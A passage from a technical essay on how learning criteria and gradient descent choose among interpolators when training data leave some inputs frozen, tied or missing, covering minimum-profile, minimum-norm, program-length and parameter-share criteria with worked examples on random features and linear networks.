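Return to the majority vote of three in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote -1 in training. Only voter 3's vote varies over the unseen patterns, so every interpolator has the form

(x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3)/2 + (a + bx3)(1 - x1)(1 - x2)

for some numbers a and b. The coefficient of x1x2x3 is b - 1/2, and it disappears only if b = 1/2. The terms of degree 2 are then ax1x2 - x1x3/2 - x2x3/2, whose squares add up to a² + 1/2. Every value of a gives degree 2, so there is a whole line of minimum-degree interpolators. The smallest profile requires a = 0, which leaves the degree-2 polynomial from before,

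(x1 + x2 + 2x3 - x1x3 - x2x3)/2.

On the two unseen patterns it gives 1 and -3, where majority gives -1 both times.

The selected function has profile (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0). It is simpler than majority by degree but larger by total size, since its squared coefficients add up to 2 and majority's add up to 1. It also treats the voters unequally. Voter 3 has influence 3/2, up from 1/2 in majority, while the other two voters stay at 1/2.

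### Frozen and tied inputs under the profile

When x1 is frozen at 1, each product that omits x1 equals the same product multiplied by x1. For example, x2 equals x1x2, and the constant 1 equals x1. The data determine only the sum of the two coefficients in each such pair. Putting the whole sum on the shorter product gives the smallest profile, so the minimum-profile interpolator never contains a frozen variable.

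The result is different when two variables are tied in training. Suppose there are two inputs, the target is x1, and x1 = x2 on every training example. The data then require the coefficients of x1 and x2 to add up to 1, and those of 1 and x1x2 to add up to 0. The smallest profile has no x1x2 term and therefore no constant term. The sum of the squares of the other two coefficients is smallest when each is 1/2, so the minimum-profile interpolator is (x1 + x2)/2.

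The target does not depend on x2 but this function does, so a learner that produced it would depend spuriously on x2. The functions x1 and x2 also fit the data and look simpler, but their squared coefficients each sum to 1 instead of 1/2, so the profile ranks both below this function, even though it uses more variables.

### Aliasing in designed experiments

Statisticians have long dealt with the same pairs of coefficients. An experiment on three factors, each set high (+1) or low (-1), has eight possible combinations. To save money, the experimenter may run only the four in which the third setting is the product of the first two. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, shows that the constraint x1x2x3 = 1 gives the complete list of what this experiment can't separate: x1 from x2x3, x2 from x1x3, and x3 from x1x2. The calculated effect of factor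 3, for example, is really its effect plus the interaction of factors 1 and 2. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) explains that the result could come from either effect alone or from some combination of both.

Experimenters resolve the ambiguity by assuming the *effect hierarchy principle*. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) defines this as the principle that effects of single factors matter more than interactions, and simple interactions matter more than complicated ones. Two other principles usually accompany it, sparsity (few effects are important) and heredity (an interaction is more plausible when its factors have effects of their own). *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017) credits Wu and Hamada's 2000 textbook with first summarizing these principles.

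The hierarchy principle assigns an observed effect to its lowest-order alias, as the smallest profile does. An experimenter chooses which combinations to leave out so that the effects of interest are aliased with interactions that are probably negligible, and can run more combinations if the result looks odd. The gaps in a machine learning data set are not chosen for this purpose. In the experiment by Abbe and colleagues in which the product of three inputs is always 1, the target contains only two-way interactions, so the hierarchy principle assigns each one to the wrong variable.

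Hierarchy can't distinguish between aliases of equal order. *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024) shows one way to proceed, in an experiment with nine factors and only 16 runs. Hierarchy selects three single factors, E, G and J. One remaining effect could be the interaction of E with J or that of D with G. Heredity allows both, because each contains a factor already thought to matter. The method divides the observed effect between them in proportion to their prior variances, which measure how large each was expected to be. If the variances are equal, each gets half, as in (x1 + x2)/2. This division is reasonable as a statement of uncertainty, and it becomes a prediction only when somebody applies the resulting formula to a combination that wasn't tested.

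### The least interpolant

Fitting a polynomial through scattered points involves a related choice. With one input, exactly one polynomial of degree below n passes through n distinct points. With two or more inputs, no fixed space of polynomials contains exactly one fit for every arrangement of n > 1 points. For example, the functions a + bx1 can match any values at two points only if the points differ in x1.

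de Boor, in *On the error in multivariate polynomial interpolation*, gives the general reason. Whether a fit exists and is unique depends on a determinant, and exchanging two of the points reverses its sign. In a plane, two points can move continuously into each other's places without meeting. The determinant changes sign on the way, so it is zero for some arrangement in between, and there the fit fails. The polynomials must therefore depend on where the points are.

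de Boor and Ron, in *The least solution for the polynomial interpolation problem*, describe a particular way to choose them. For each training point with coordinates p1 and p2, take the exponential function e^(p1x1 + p2x2). Form all weighted sums of these exponentials, expand each one as a power series, and keep only its lowest-degree part that isn't zero. The polynomials obtained in this way, together with their sums, contain exactly one fit to any labels. That fit is the *least interpolant*.

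In the tied example, with x1 = x2, the training points are (1, 1) and (-1, -1), and the exponentials are e^(x1 + x2) and e^(-x1 - x2). Their sum begins with the constant 2, and their difference begins with 2(x1 + x2). The available polynomials are therefore a + b(x1 + x2), and the one that matches x1 in training is (x1 + x2)/2. If x1 is frozen instead, the points are (1, 1) and (1, -1), and the difference of the exponentials begins with 2x2, so the available polynomials are a + bx2, which do not contain x1.

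Both results illustrate a general property, which de Boor's *On interpolation by radial polynomials* states for finite sets of points with real coordinates. Moving an input at right angles to the smallest flat surface that contains all the training points doesn't change the least interpolant's value. When x1 is frozen, that surface lies inside x1 = 1, so changing x1 has no effect. In the example with target x2² + x2 + 1, the least interpolant is the target itself, provided x2 takes at least three values in training.

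No polynomial with the same training values has a lower degree than the least interpolant, so the least interpolant is always a minimum-degree interpolator. In the same note, de Boor examines a method of Schaback's that also keeps the degree as low as possible and, like the least interpolant, ignores directions perpendicular to the data. For four points in a plane, both methods use linear functions plus one quadratic. The two quadratics usually differ, but they are the same when the points are the corners of a square.

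On two-valued inputs, the least interpolant is the minimum-profile interpolator for any training domain. This follows from two facts in de Boor's note on the interpolation error. First, the available polynomials contain no squared variables when every coordinate is +1 or -1. Second, if a polynomial h without squared variables is zero at all the training points, the products of its highest-degree coefficients with the corresponding coefficients of the least interpolant sum to zero. Adding h to the least interpolant therefore leaves the profile unchanged above the degree of h and increases it at that degree by the sum of the squares of h's highest-degree coefficients. Every other interpolator is the least interpolant plus some nonzero h of this kind, so it has a larger profile.

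The agreement makes the smallest profile look less arbitrary, since de Boor and Ron started from the geometry of the points and never ranked functions by squared coefficients. But it is not evidence that the selected function is likely to be the target.

### Fewest variables

*Learning with Many Irrelevant Features* (Almuallim and Dietterich, 1991) studies the preference for a function that fits the data and uses as few inputs as possible. Its FOCUS algorithm tries sets of inputs from smallest to largest until it finds one that determines the training labels. A set fails if two training examples agree on all its inputs but have different labels.

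This criterion removes any frozen variable, because an input that never changes can't distinguish two examples. In the tied example it removes one of the two copies but doesn't determine which. The functions x1 and x2 use one variable each, while (x1 + x2)/2, which the smallest-profile criterion selects, uses two.

When one pair of values is missing, counting variables often fails to single out an interpolator. Every interpolator of x1x2 uses both inputs, and every interpolator in the majority example uses all three, so the count gives no basis for choosing between different ways of combining them.

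### Smallest parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The *minimum-norm solution* is the list of parameters that fits the data and has the smallest sum of squares. If the output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, with the parameters as weights, there is only one minimum-norm solution, because the average of two different tied solutions would also fit the data and have a smaller sum of squares. In a network with several trained layers, different lists can tie, and they may represent different functions.

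The minimum-norm interpolator depends on how the model uses its parameters. Suppose first that the parameters are the coefficients of a polynomial, one for each product of variables. On two-valued inputs, the sum of the squared coefficients equals the average squared output over all patterns. The outputs on the training domain are fixed, so the norm is smallest when the output is 0 at every unseen pattern, whatever the target is.

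Now suppose that the criterion penalizes products of more variables more heavily. For the random features model, Abbe and colleagues prove that the coefficient on a product of k variables is at most of the order of the norm of the output weight vector divided by the square root of d^k, where d is the number of inputs. A coefficient of fixed size therefore requires the sum of squared output weights to grow at least in proportion to d^k. A simplified criterion penalizes each product by exactly d^k times its squared coefficient.

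In the missing-pair example, every interpolator is x1x2 + c(1 - x1)(1 - x2). The coefficients are c for the constant, -c for each single variable and 1 + c for x1x2, so the total cost is

c² + 2dc² + d²(1 + c)².

The minimum is at c = -d²/(d + 1)², where x1x2 has coefficient (2d + 1)/(d + 1)². With d = 1, all products have equal weight, the coefficient is 3/4, and the output at the missing pattern is 0. The coefficient falls to about 0.12 at d = 15 and about 0.02 at d = 100. As d grows, the solution approaches x1 + x2 - 1, the minimum-profile interpolator. A profile comparison is the limiting case in which no reduction at lower degrees can compensate for any increase at a higher one.

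### Shortest program

A function can also count as simple if a short program computes it. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) measure program length for Transformers in RASP-L, a small programming language whose programs can be converted into Transformer weights. RASP-L has no loops or branches, and each line needs at most one Transformer layer. They propose as a working model that a Transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. They compare this to minimum description length, the statistical principle of preferring the shortest adequate description, and to Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

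Program length can compare rules that apply to inputs of any length. For example, a program can count from a to b by repeatedly adding one to the last number written and stopping at b, whether that takes 5 numbers or 500. A polynomial in a fixed number of variables, however, has no value on a longer input. Zhou and colleagues also describe a simple setting in which program length correctly predicts what Transformers do on unseen inputs and lowest degree does not.

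One of their conditions for success is that no shorter program agrees with the task on the training data and disagrees with it elsewhere. If such a program exists, a learner of this kind would find it and fit the data perfectly with the wrong rule.

The shortest program depends on the language, and there can be ties. In a toy language, formulas consist of variables, the number 1, and the operations +, -, ×, min and max, and their length is the number of symbols. For the missing pair, x1 × x2 has three symbols and x1 + x2 - 1 has five, so the minimum-profile interpolator is not the shortest. But min(x1, x2) also fits with three symbols, and it gives -1 at the missing pattern, while x1 × x2 gives 1.

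For majority with the same pair missing, exactly two functions, max(min(x1, x2), x3) and max(x1x2, x3), have five-symbol formulas that fit, and neither is majority. If the language added a single operation for the majority of three, majority would need only four symbols. Rewriting the inputs can change a ranking much as changing the language does.

### Largest share of parameter space

The last criterion selects the function that random draws of a model's parameters produce most often, counting only the draws that fit the data. A function is simple in this sense if many parameter settings produce it. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, study such random draws when another model of the same kind supplies the labels. They prove that the error on new inputs becomes exactly zero once the number of training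 examples passes a threshold, which depends on the geometry of the parameter settings that fit. This is good evidence that a model's structure can account for much of the generalization often credited to the training algorithm. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to a region missing from the training data, because the number of examples can grow without limit while none comes from that region.

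A very small model shows what the criterion selects. Its output is the sign of b + w1x1 + w2x2, with b, w1 and w2 drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. If the target is x2 and x1 is frozen at 1, a draw fits when w2 > |b + w1|. The fitting draws produce three functions. About 55 percent of them produce x2, which ignores x1. The other two functions match x2 when x1 = 1, but when x1 = -1 one always gives +1 and the other always gives -1. Each accounts for about 22 percent, so almost half of the fitting draws depend on x1.

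In the tied example, x1 and x2 account for about 36 percent each, and min(x1, x2) and max(x1, x2) for about 14 percent each. The average (x1 + x2)/2 never occurs, because this model can output only +1 or -1.

With the missing pair, every fitting draw gives min(x1, x2). The three seen labels force b - w1 - w2 to be negative, so the output at (-1, -1) is always -1. This model cannot represent the target x1x2. For majority, the model needs a third input and weight. Majority then accounts for two thirds of the fitting draws and max(min(x1, x2), x3) for the other third, so here the criterion selects the target.

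### The criteria applied to the same problems

In the table, M stands for (x1 + x2 + 2x3 - x1x3 - x2x3)/2, and c is any number. The parameter norm is the one that weights all products equally, program length is measured in the toy language, and the share of parameter space is computed for the sign model.

| Criterion | Target x2, x1 = 1 in training | Target x1, x1 = x2 in training | Target x1x2, (-1, -1) missing | Majority, x1 = x2 = -1 missing |
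|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest degree | x2 + c(1 - x1) | cx1 + (1 - c)x2 | x1 + x2 - 1 | M + c(1 - x1)(1 - x2) |
| Smallest profile | x2 | (x1 + x2)/2 | x1 + x2 - 1 | M |
| Fewest variables | x2 | x1 or x2 | every interpolator | every interpolator |
| Smallest norm | (x2 + x1x2)/2 | (x1 + x2)/2 | (x1 + x2 + 3x1x2 - 1)/4 | majority + (1 - x1)(1 - x2)/4 |
| Shortest program | x2 | x1 or x2 | x1x2 or min(x1, x2) | max(min(x1, x2), x3) or max(x1x2, x3) |
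| Largest share | x2 | x1 or x2 | min(x1, x2) | majority |

Only the smallest profile and the smallest norm give a single answer in every column, and averaging two candidates proves that each answer is unique. For the missing pair, excluding the row that allows anything, the table contains four different outputs at (-1, -1): -3 for the smallest profile, 0 for the smallest norm, -1 for the largest share, and 1 or -1 for the shortest program. In the last column, only the largest share singles out majority. Counting variables allows majority but does not single it out, and the other four criteria reject it.

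The criteria agree most in the frozen column, where four of the six select the target, x2. Smallest norm instead splits the coefficient between x2 and x1x2, because this lowers the norm, and lowest degree does not select a single interpolator.

In the tied column, a criterion that selects one variable gives a riskier interpolator than the average, (x1 + x2)/2. On the unseen patterns, where x1 and x2 differ, the average always outputs 0, so its squared error is 1 whichever variable is the target. A single variable has an error of 0 if it is the target and 4 if it is not. If the two variables are equally likely to be the target, the expected error of choosing one is 2, so the average does better by this measure even though it always depends on an irrelevant input. For a yes-or-no decision, however, choosing one variable is right half the time, while an output of 0 gives no decision.

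## How gradient descent chooses when an input is frozen

A training algorithm only changes a model's parameters in small steps until the model fits the data, and none of these criteria is written into it. We can find out which criterion describes the result by following those steps, starting with a case small enough to solve by hand.

### A constant and a frozen input

Suppose the correct label is always 1 and x1 = 1 throughout training. The model is b + w·x1, with an adjustable bias b and weight w. It outputs b + w on every training example, so it fits the data whenever b + w = 1. One such fit is b = 1 and w = 0, which ignores x1. Another is b = 0 and w = 1, which outputs -1 when x1 = -1.

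Gradient descent moves each parameter against the derivative of the loss, which here is half the squared error, (b + w - 1)²/2. Because x1 = 1, the derivatives with respect to b and w are both b + w - 1. Each step therefore changes b and w by equal amounts, and if both start at zero they stay equal and stop at 1/2. The trained model is 1/2 + x1/2. At x1 = -1 it outputs 0, although the constant function 1 also fits and doesn't use x1.

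Equal steps also keep b - w constant. Since b - w is the model's output at x1 = -1, training doesn't change the output at this unseen input. For example, if b starts at 0.3 and w at -0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the output at x1 = -1 is 0.4 both before and after training. Smaller starting values only bring this output closer to 0.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, pulls parameters towards zero by adding a penalty of λ(b² + w²)/2 to the loss, for some small λ. The difference b - w now shrinks exponentially, so the starting values stop mattering and the parameters settle at b = w = 1/(2 + λ). For small λ, this is nearly the same even split as before. If the penalty applies to w alone, w goes to 0 and b goes to 1, so the model ignores x1.

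The units of the input matter too. Suppose the model receives s·x1 instead of x1, for some positive number s. Each step in w is now s times the step in b, so starting from zero w = s·b. A fit requires b + s·w = 1, which gives b = 1/(1 + s²). The coefficient of x1 in the learned function is s·w, or

s²/(1 + s²).

With s = 2 the coefficient is 4/5, and with s = 1/10 it is about 0.01. Rescaling a column that never varies adds no information, and the model can still represent the same functions, but the model learns a different one.

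The formula also depends on the optimizer. Adam, which Abbe and colleagues use to train their Transformers, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its gradient. The factor s then cancels, b and w again change by equal amounts, and the coefficient of x1 is s/(1 + s). For s = 1/10 this is about 0.09, nine times as large as under plain gradient descent.

### Why gradient descent from zero gives the minimum-norm solution

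The even split is a case of a general rule for models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. These functions are called features, and the weights are the parameters. In the example above, the features are 1 and s·x1. The values of all the features on a training example form a vector.

With squared error, the gradient from one example is the error on that example times its feature vector. Every step therefore adds a linear combination of the training feature vectors to the parameters. If the parameters start at zero, they are always such a combination.

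Let a be the parameter vector at the end of training, and let a + z be any other vector that fits the data. Both give the same outputs in training, so z contributes nothing to any of those outputs, which means that z is perpendicular to every training feature vector. It is then perpendicular to a as well, and by Pythagoras' theorem

|a + z|² = |a|² + |z|².

So a is the shortest parameter vector that fits.

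Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives this proof and notes that it identifies the final solution provided that training reaches a perfect fit. Training does so in a model of this kind because the errors shrink exponentially. From any other starting point, the part of the parameters perpendicular to the training features never changes, and training ends at the fit closest to the start. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, surveys this result and harder related results for deeper networks. Pushkin and colleagues point out that the rule also covers stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step.

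The rule depends on the length of a particular list of parameters, so rewriting the model with different parameters can change the solution. One of Zhao's examples has two nonnegative parameters, b and w, with b + 2w = 1. This is the model above with s = 2. Ordinary gradient descent from zero gives b = 1/5 and w = 2/5, so x1 has a coefficient of 4/5. Zhao then writes each parameter as the square of a new one and starts the new ones close to zero. The bias b moves to 0 and w to 1/2, which gives x1 a coefficient of 1. A squared parameter grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so w's faster growth compounds, and w is much larger than b by the time the model fits the data. In general, this version selects the fit with the smallest sum of the original parameters, while ordinary gradient descent selects the one with the smallest sum of their squares.

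Changing the algorithm can have a similar effect. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) describes mirror descent, a family of algorithms that each end at the fit that minimizes a chosen function of the parameters. Ordinary gradient descent is the member that minimizes the sum of squares. The choice of function hardly matters in the unscaled example, since any strictly convex function that treats b and w alike gives 1/2 each. With s = 1/10, however, minimizing the sum of tenth powers leaves a coefficient of about 0.07 on x1, compared with 0.01 for squares. The paper cites an image-classification experiment in which a tenth-power version did better than plain gradient descent on ordinary test images, even though it relies more on the frozen input in the scaled example.

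### Random features: what a higher-degree term costs

The random features model trains only its output weights, so gradient descent started from zero gives the minimum-norm solution. Abbe and colleagues prove that when each input is +1 or -1, this solution approaches the minimum-profile interpolator as the number of inputs d grows. The theorem requires that the target depend on a fixed number of inputs and that the restriction on the training data involve only those inputs. In the proven limit, the number of random features goes to infinity first, and then d does.

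Each feature has the form σ(w·x + b), where σ is a fixed function called the activation, and b and every entry of w are random with mean 0 and variance 1/d. To see how large each term in a feature is, take σ(z) = (1 + z)². Since every xi² equals 1, the feature expands to

(1 + b)² + (w1² + ... + wd²) + 2(1 + b)(w1x1 + ... + wdxd) + 2w1w2x1x2 + ...,

where the remaining terms are the other products of two variables. The constant has a mean square of about 4. The coefficient of x1 is 2(1 + b)w1, with a mean square of about 4/d. The coefficient of x1x2 is 2w1w2, with a mean square of 4/d². Each extra variable in a product costs a factor of d, because it brings in another small random weight.

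For other activations, the upper bound follows from counting. The feature has roughly d^k/k! terms that are products of k variables, and by symmetry they all have the same mean square. These mean squares add up to at most the mean square of the whole feature, which stays bounded as d grows, so each is at most of order d^(-k). The proof also needs them not to be much smaller than this, which has to be assumed about the activation.

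The coefficients of two different products are uncorrelated. Some variable xi appears in only one of the products. Reversing the sign of its random weight wi reverses the sign of that product's coefficient and leaves the other coefficient unchanged. Both signs of wi are equally likely, so the two coefficients multiplied together average to zero.

This makes it possible to price each term separately. Write M(T) for the mean square of the coefficient of product T. With very many features, the smallest sum of squared output weights that produces a function g is

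the sum, over all products T, of (coefficient of T in g)² / M(T).

If M(T) is of order d^(-k), a term of degree k adds a penalty equal to its squared coefficient times a factor of order d^k. The earlier averaging argument removes every irrelevant free variable, which leaves a fixed number of possible terms. As d grows, the penalty on the highest-degree terms therefore outweighs the penalties on all lower-degree terms, and the interpolator with the smallest total penalty approaches the one with the smallest profile.

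For a frozen input the calculation is short. Suppose the target is x1x2 and x1 = 1 in training, so the coefficients of x1x2 and x2 must add up to 1. If their costs are exactly d² and d, the solution puts

1/(1 + d)

on x1x2 and the rest on x2. The same fraction applies when x1 competes with the constant. This is s²/(1 + s²) with s² = 1/d, so the random features model behaves like the two-parameter model with its frozen input scaled down by the square root of d. Gradient descent has no preference for low degree as such. The random features contain less of the higher-degree terms, and the minimum-norm rule does the rest.

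With 15 inputs the fraction is 1/16, and it is above zero for any finite number of inputs. Experiments by Abbe and colleagues are consistent with this. With 15 inputs and 8,192 random features, they found a small *leakage*, the weight a learned function keeps on a higher-degree term that a lower-degree term could replace. On the missing-pair task, the random features model's leakage fell when they raised the number of inputs to 40.

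Assigning each term a separate penalty relies on the inputs being two-valued. For real-valued inputs, different terms are generally correlated, and the conclusion can fail, for reasons given in a later section.

### Activations that break the rule

Abbe and colleagues call an activation *strongly expressive* if its features contain enough of every term up to the degree of interest. A continuous activation that grows no faster than a polynomial meets this condition if the early coefficients in its Hermite expansion (in a standard family of polynomials) are all nonzero. The function (1 + z)^k meets it up to degree k.

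Removing the 1, which leaves σ(z) = z², is enough to cause a failure. The coefficient of x1 in a feature is then 2bw1, and the coefficient of x1x2 is 2w1w2. Both have a mean square of 4/d², so gradient descent no longer favors a single variable over a product of two. If the target is x2 and x1 is frozen at 1, the model learns (x2 + x1x2)/2 however large d is, and this outputs 0 whenever x1 = -1. Gradient descent still favors the constant over x1, because the mean square of the constant's coefficient doesn't shrink as d grows.

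The more important exception is ReLU, one of the most widely used activations in neural networks, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its Hermite coefficients are zero at every odd degree from 3 upwards, so terms of degree 3 appear in the features with a mean square of order 1/d⁴ instead of 1/d³, the same order as terms of degree 4. Terms of degrees 5 and 6 likewise have the same order as each other.

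| Degree of the term | Mean square, strongly expressive activation | Mean square, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/d | 1/d |
| 2 | 1/d² | 1/d² |
| 3 | 1/d³ | 1/d⁴ |
| 4 | 1/d⁴ | 1/d⁴ |

A ReLU model learns degree-2 terms in preference to degree-3 terms, but it does not necessarily learn degree-3 terms in preference to degree-4 terms. Abbe and colleagues tested this with the target x0x1x2 + x0x3x4x5 and x0 frozen at 1. The minimum-profile interpolator is x1x2 + x3x4x5, and random features with the activation (1 + z)^6 learned it. With ReLU, the model replaced x0x1x2 with x1x2 as predicted, but it did not replace x0x3x4x5 with x3x4x5. It gave those two terms equal coefficients, so they cancel when x0 = -1.

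The target in that experiment does use x0. But a target of x1x2 + x3x4x5 would give the same training labels and therefore the same trained model, whose dependence on x0 would then be spurious. Increasing d would not remove this dependence, since the two terms shrink in the features at the same rate. A frozen input can therefore keep a large coefficient in a model that satisfies every other condition of the theorem, simply because of the shape of the activation.

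### Small starting weights in diagonal networks

Random features models don't train their first layer. For networks that train every layer, Abbe and colleagues have proofs only in the linear case, where both the network and the target are a bias plus a weighted sum of the inputs. In that case, the only way to lower the degree is to replace a frozen input with the constant 1.

They begin with *diagonal linear networks*, in which each input's coefficient is a product of L weights that belong only to that input, while the bias is a single parameter. For one frozen input and L = 2, the model is b + uv·x1. If the correct label is 1, the remaining error is r = 1 - b - uv. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in continuous time, b grows at rate r, u at rate vr and v at rate ur.

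At the start, b moves at full speed. The other two barely move, since the rate of each is multiplied by the small value of the other. If u and v both start at α and b starts at 0, then u = v = αe^b throughout, and training ends when

b + α²e^(2b) = 1.

The second term is the coefficient of x1.

| Starting value α | Final coefficient of x1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 |
| 0.01 | 0.0007 |

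Starting near zero didn't affect the even split in the earlier model, which had a single weight w. Here the coefficient of x1 is a product of two numbers, and starting near zero removes almost all dependence on x1. The product form doesn't change which functions the model can represent, but it delays the coefficient's growth until the bias has done most of the fitting.

The theorem extends this to any number of inputs and any depth L of at least 2. For every tolerance ε there is a starting scale such that, if all parameters start at random values below it, the training loss goes to zero and the frozen input's coefficient stays below ε, with probability 1. The proof first shows that the error in the constant part of the output shrinks at least as fast as e^(-t), so it is nearly gone after a time that depends on ε but not on the starting scale. If the starting weights were small enough, the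 frozen input's product is still tiny by that time. From then on, the error in the constant part keeps the same sign, so the bias and the product move in the same direction, and neither can move further than the small remaining error.

The proof also gives an upper limit on the starting scale, which increases with depth. For a label of 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.000004 at depth 2, 0.07 at depth 3 and 0.18 at depth 4. The depth-2 limit is far lower than necessary in the one-input example, where a starting scale of 0.1 gives a coefficient of 0.065.

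The result depends on the bias being a single parameter. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies diagonal networks with no such bias, where every coefficient is a product. It describes early training as a race between coefficients to stop being negligible. A coefficient's starting weights set the distance it must cover, and the strength of its input's correlation with the labels sets its speed. In a three-layer network whose starting weights have scale s, the race takes time proportional to 1/s, but the winner then fits the data in a time that doesn't depend on s. As s goes to zero, the winner fits as much of the data as it can before any other coefficient has grown.

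Suppose the constant also enters such a network through a product of three weights, attached to an input that always equals 1. This input and x1 are identical in training, so their coefficients change at the same speed, and the one with the shorter distance to cover ends up fitting the whole label. If both sets of weights start at random values from the same distribution, x1's coefficient does this half the time, and the trained model then outputs -1 at x1 = -1. Small starting weights protect a network from depending on a frozen input when some other parameter can supply the constant without first having to grow, but they are not enough on their own.

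Starting values also matter in related network designs. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies networks in which each coefficient is the difference between two powers, u^L - v^L. It shows that the path of the coefficients depends on the two starting values only through their geometric mean and their ratio.

### Fully connected linear networks

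In a diagonal network, the weights on a frozen input are separate from the weights on the other inputs. Most networks are *fully connected*, meaning every input feeds every hidden unit. A two-layer linear network of this kind has first-layer weights, a bias for each hidden unit, output weights and an output bias. As the output weights grow to fit the other inputs, they also magnify the frozen input's contribution to the hidden units.

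Since x1 always equals 1 in training, the weight from x1 to a hidden unit has the same gradient as that unit's bias. The difference between them therefore stays constant, as b - w did in the two-parameter model, so it is enough to show that the hidden biases stay small.

For two layers, Abbe and colleagues prove this in three phases, for targets that depend on at least one input that isn't frozen.

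1. The output bias fits the constant part of the label. Its gradient has ordinary size from the first step, while every other gradient is proportional to the starting scale.
2. The first-layer weights and the output weights grow together and fit the other inputs. The gradient of each hidden bias is the remaining error in the constant multiplied by an output weight, and that error is already close to zero.
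3. The loss falls exponentially, which limits how far any parameter can still move.

As the starting scale goes to zero, so does the coefficient of the frozen input.

The analysis of the second phase assumes that the squared output weights initially add up to more than the squared first-layer weights plus a term for the hidden biases. Common settings, such as the defaults in the software library PyTorch, violate this condition. PyTorch draws each weight uniformly between plus and minus one over the square root of the number of inputs to its layer, so the squared output weights add up to about 1/3 on average, and the squared first-layer weights to about 1/3 times the number of hidden units. Abbe and colleagues say that only this part of their analysis needs the condition, so it may be a limitation of the proof more than of the networks.

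They conjecture that the result holds for fully connected linear networks of any depth. The first phase carries over to deeper networks, and the third can be extended to them. The second is the obstacle, because a deeper network may fit the remaining inputs in several stages, each of which needs its own analysis. As evidence, they trained a four-layer network with 256 units in each hidden layer on a linear target with 13 inputs, starting from PyTorch's default weights multiplied by a scale factor. As the factor decreased, the output bias came to supply the whole constant, and the contributions of the other three layers' biases went to zero. The default proportions violate the two-layer condition, so these runs give some support to the view that the condition isn't essential.

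The conjecture still appears to be open. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the stage-by-stage pattern of training from small weights, and lists establishing that pattern for the whole of training as an open problem, especially in deeper networks. Zhao and colleagues have since traced the whole training path for deep diagonal networks, but their model leaves out the interaction between inputs that makes the fully connected case hard.

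*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) proves that deep linear networks with bias terms begin by learning the best constant output, ignoring the input, and reports the same early phase in convolutional networks trained on images. This supports the first phase of the argument, but it doesn't establish which parameters produce the constant, because 1/2 + x1/2 is also constant on the training data. The paper also finds that the early phase can occur without bias terms, driven by correlations in the inputs. A frozen input can serve as the missing bias, and a network that uses it this way depends on it heavily.

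### The error on unseen inputs

In all these models, the size of the error at x1 = -1 depends on how the coefficient of x1 in the learned function compares with the one in the target. Let the target be linear with coefficient c on x1, and let the learned function have coefficient m. Both functions give the same outputs when x1 = 1. Moving to x1 = -1 lowers the target's output by 2c and the learned output by 2m, so the squared error on every unseen input is

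4(c - m)².

If small starting weights have made m close to zero, this error is approximately 4c², or four times the influence of x1 on the target, as it is for any model that ignores x1. Abbe and colleagues give this result plus a term that vanishes with the leakage. They add that the error equals the influence, without the factor of 4, if error is defined as half the squared difference averaged over seen and unseen inputs together.

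The largest coefficient in the 13-input target above is 2.5. If the input with that coefficient were frozen, its influence would be 6.25. A network that ignored it would have a training loss close to zero but a mean squared error of about 25 on the unseen half of the input space.

The formula extends to nonlinear functions. If x1 is multiplied by B in the target and by B' in the learned function, the two outputs at x1 = -1 differ by twice the difference between B and B'. The mean squared error on the unseen domain is therefore four times the influence of x1 on the difference between the target and the learned function. A model has no error there only if it has learned the target's dependence on x1, which may be no dependence at all.

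In the two-parameter problem, the constant target 1 and the target x1 give the same labels. The table gives the error for each target, using d = 15 and the simplified costs for the random features model.

| Model and training | Coefficient of x1 | Error if the target is 1 | Error if the target is x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b + w·x1, from zero | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Same, with the input doubled | 0.8 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
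| Input doubled, parameters squared, tiny start | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Random features, 15 inputs | 0.0625 | 0.016 | 3.52 |
| b + uv·x1, starting at u = v = 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.017 | 3.50 |

In every row, gradient descent fits the same labels perfectly. The coefficient of x1 ranges from almost 0 to 1 because of differences in the scale of the input, how the model combines its parameters, and where those parameters start.

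## Real-valued inputs: models that use a variable the target ignores

On two-valued inputs, the random features model usually loses its dependence on a frozen input as the number of inputs grows. With real-valued inputs, Pushkin and colleagues found that the same kind of model can give a frozen input a large coefficient, even when the correct label is always 1.

The difference comes from squares. If x2 is always 1 or -1, then x2² is always 1 and adds only a constant, but if x2 can take three or more values, x2² is a separate function. Random features contain such squares, and fitting the data exactly requires removing the unneeded ones.

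The results cover two versions of the random features model. In the *sparse regime*, which Abbe and colleagues studied, the target uses only a few of the d inputs, the random first-layer weights and biases have variance 1/d, and d grows. In the *small-feature regime*, d stays fixed and the variance, written ε below, tends to zero. Here d can take any value and the target can use every input, but the first-layer weights must be much smaller than usual.

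### A guarantee about degree

The main theorem of Pushkin and colleagues concerns the small-feature regime. Let p be the lowest degree of any polynomial that fits the training data. As the number of features goes to infinity, and then ε goes to zero, the learned function approaches the set of polynomials of degree at most p.

The activation must be a polynomial whose coefficients are all nonzero, such as (1 + z)², and the target must be a polynomial of no higher degree than the activation. The training domain can be any part of the input space, even a finite set of points. For other targets, gradient descent on the squared error acts as if the target were the closest polynomial the model can represent, and the theorem applies to that polynomial.

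The proof compares norms:

1. In a random feature, the coefficient of a degree-k term has a size of order ε^(k/2), because it contains k small random weights.
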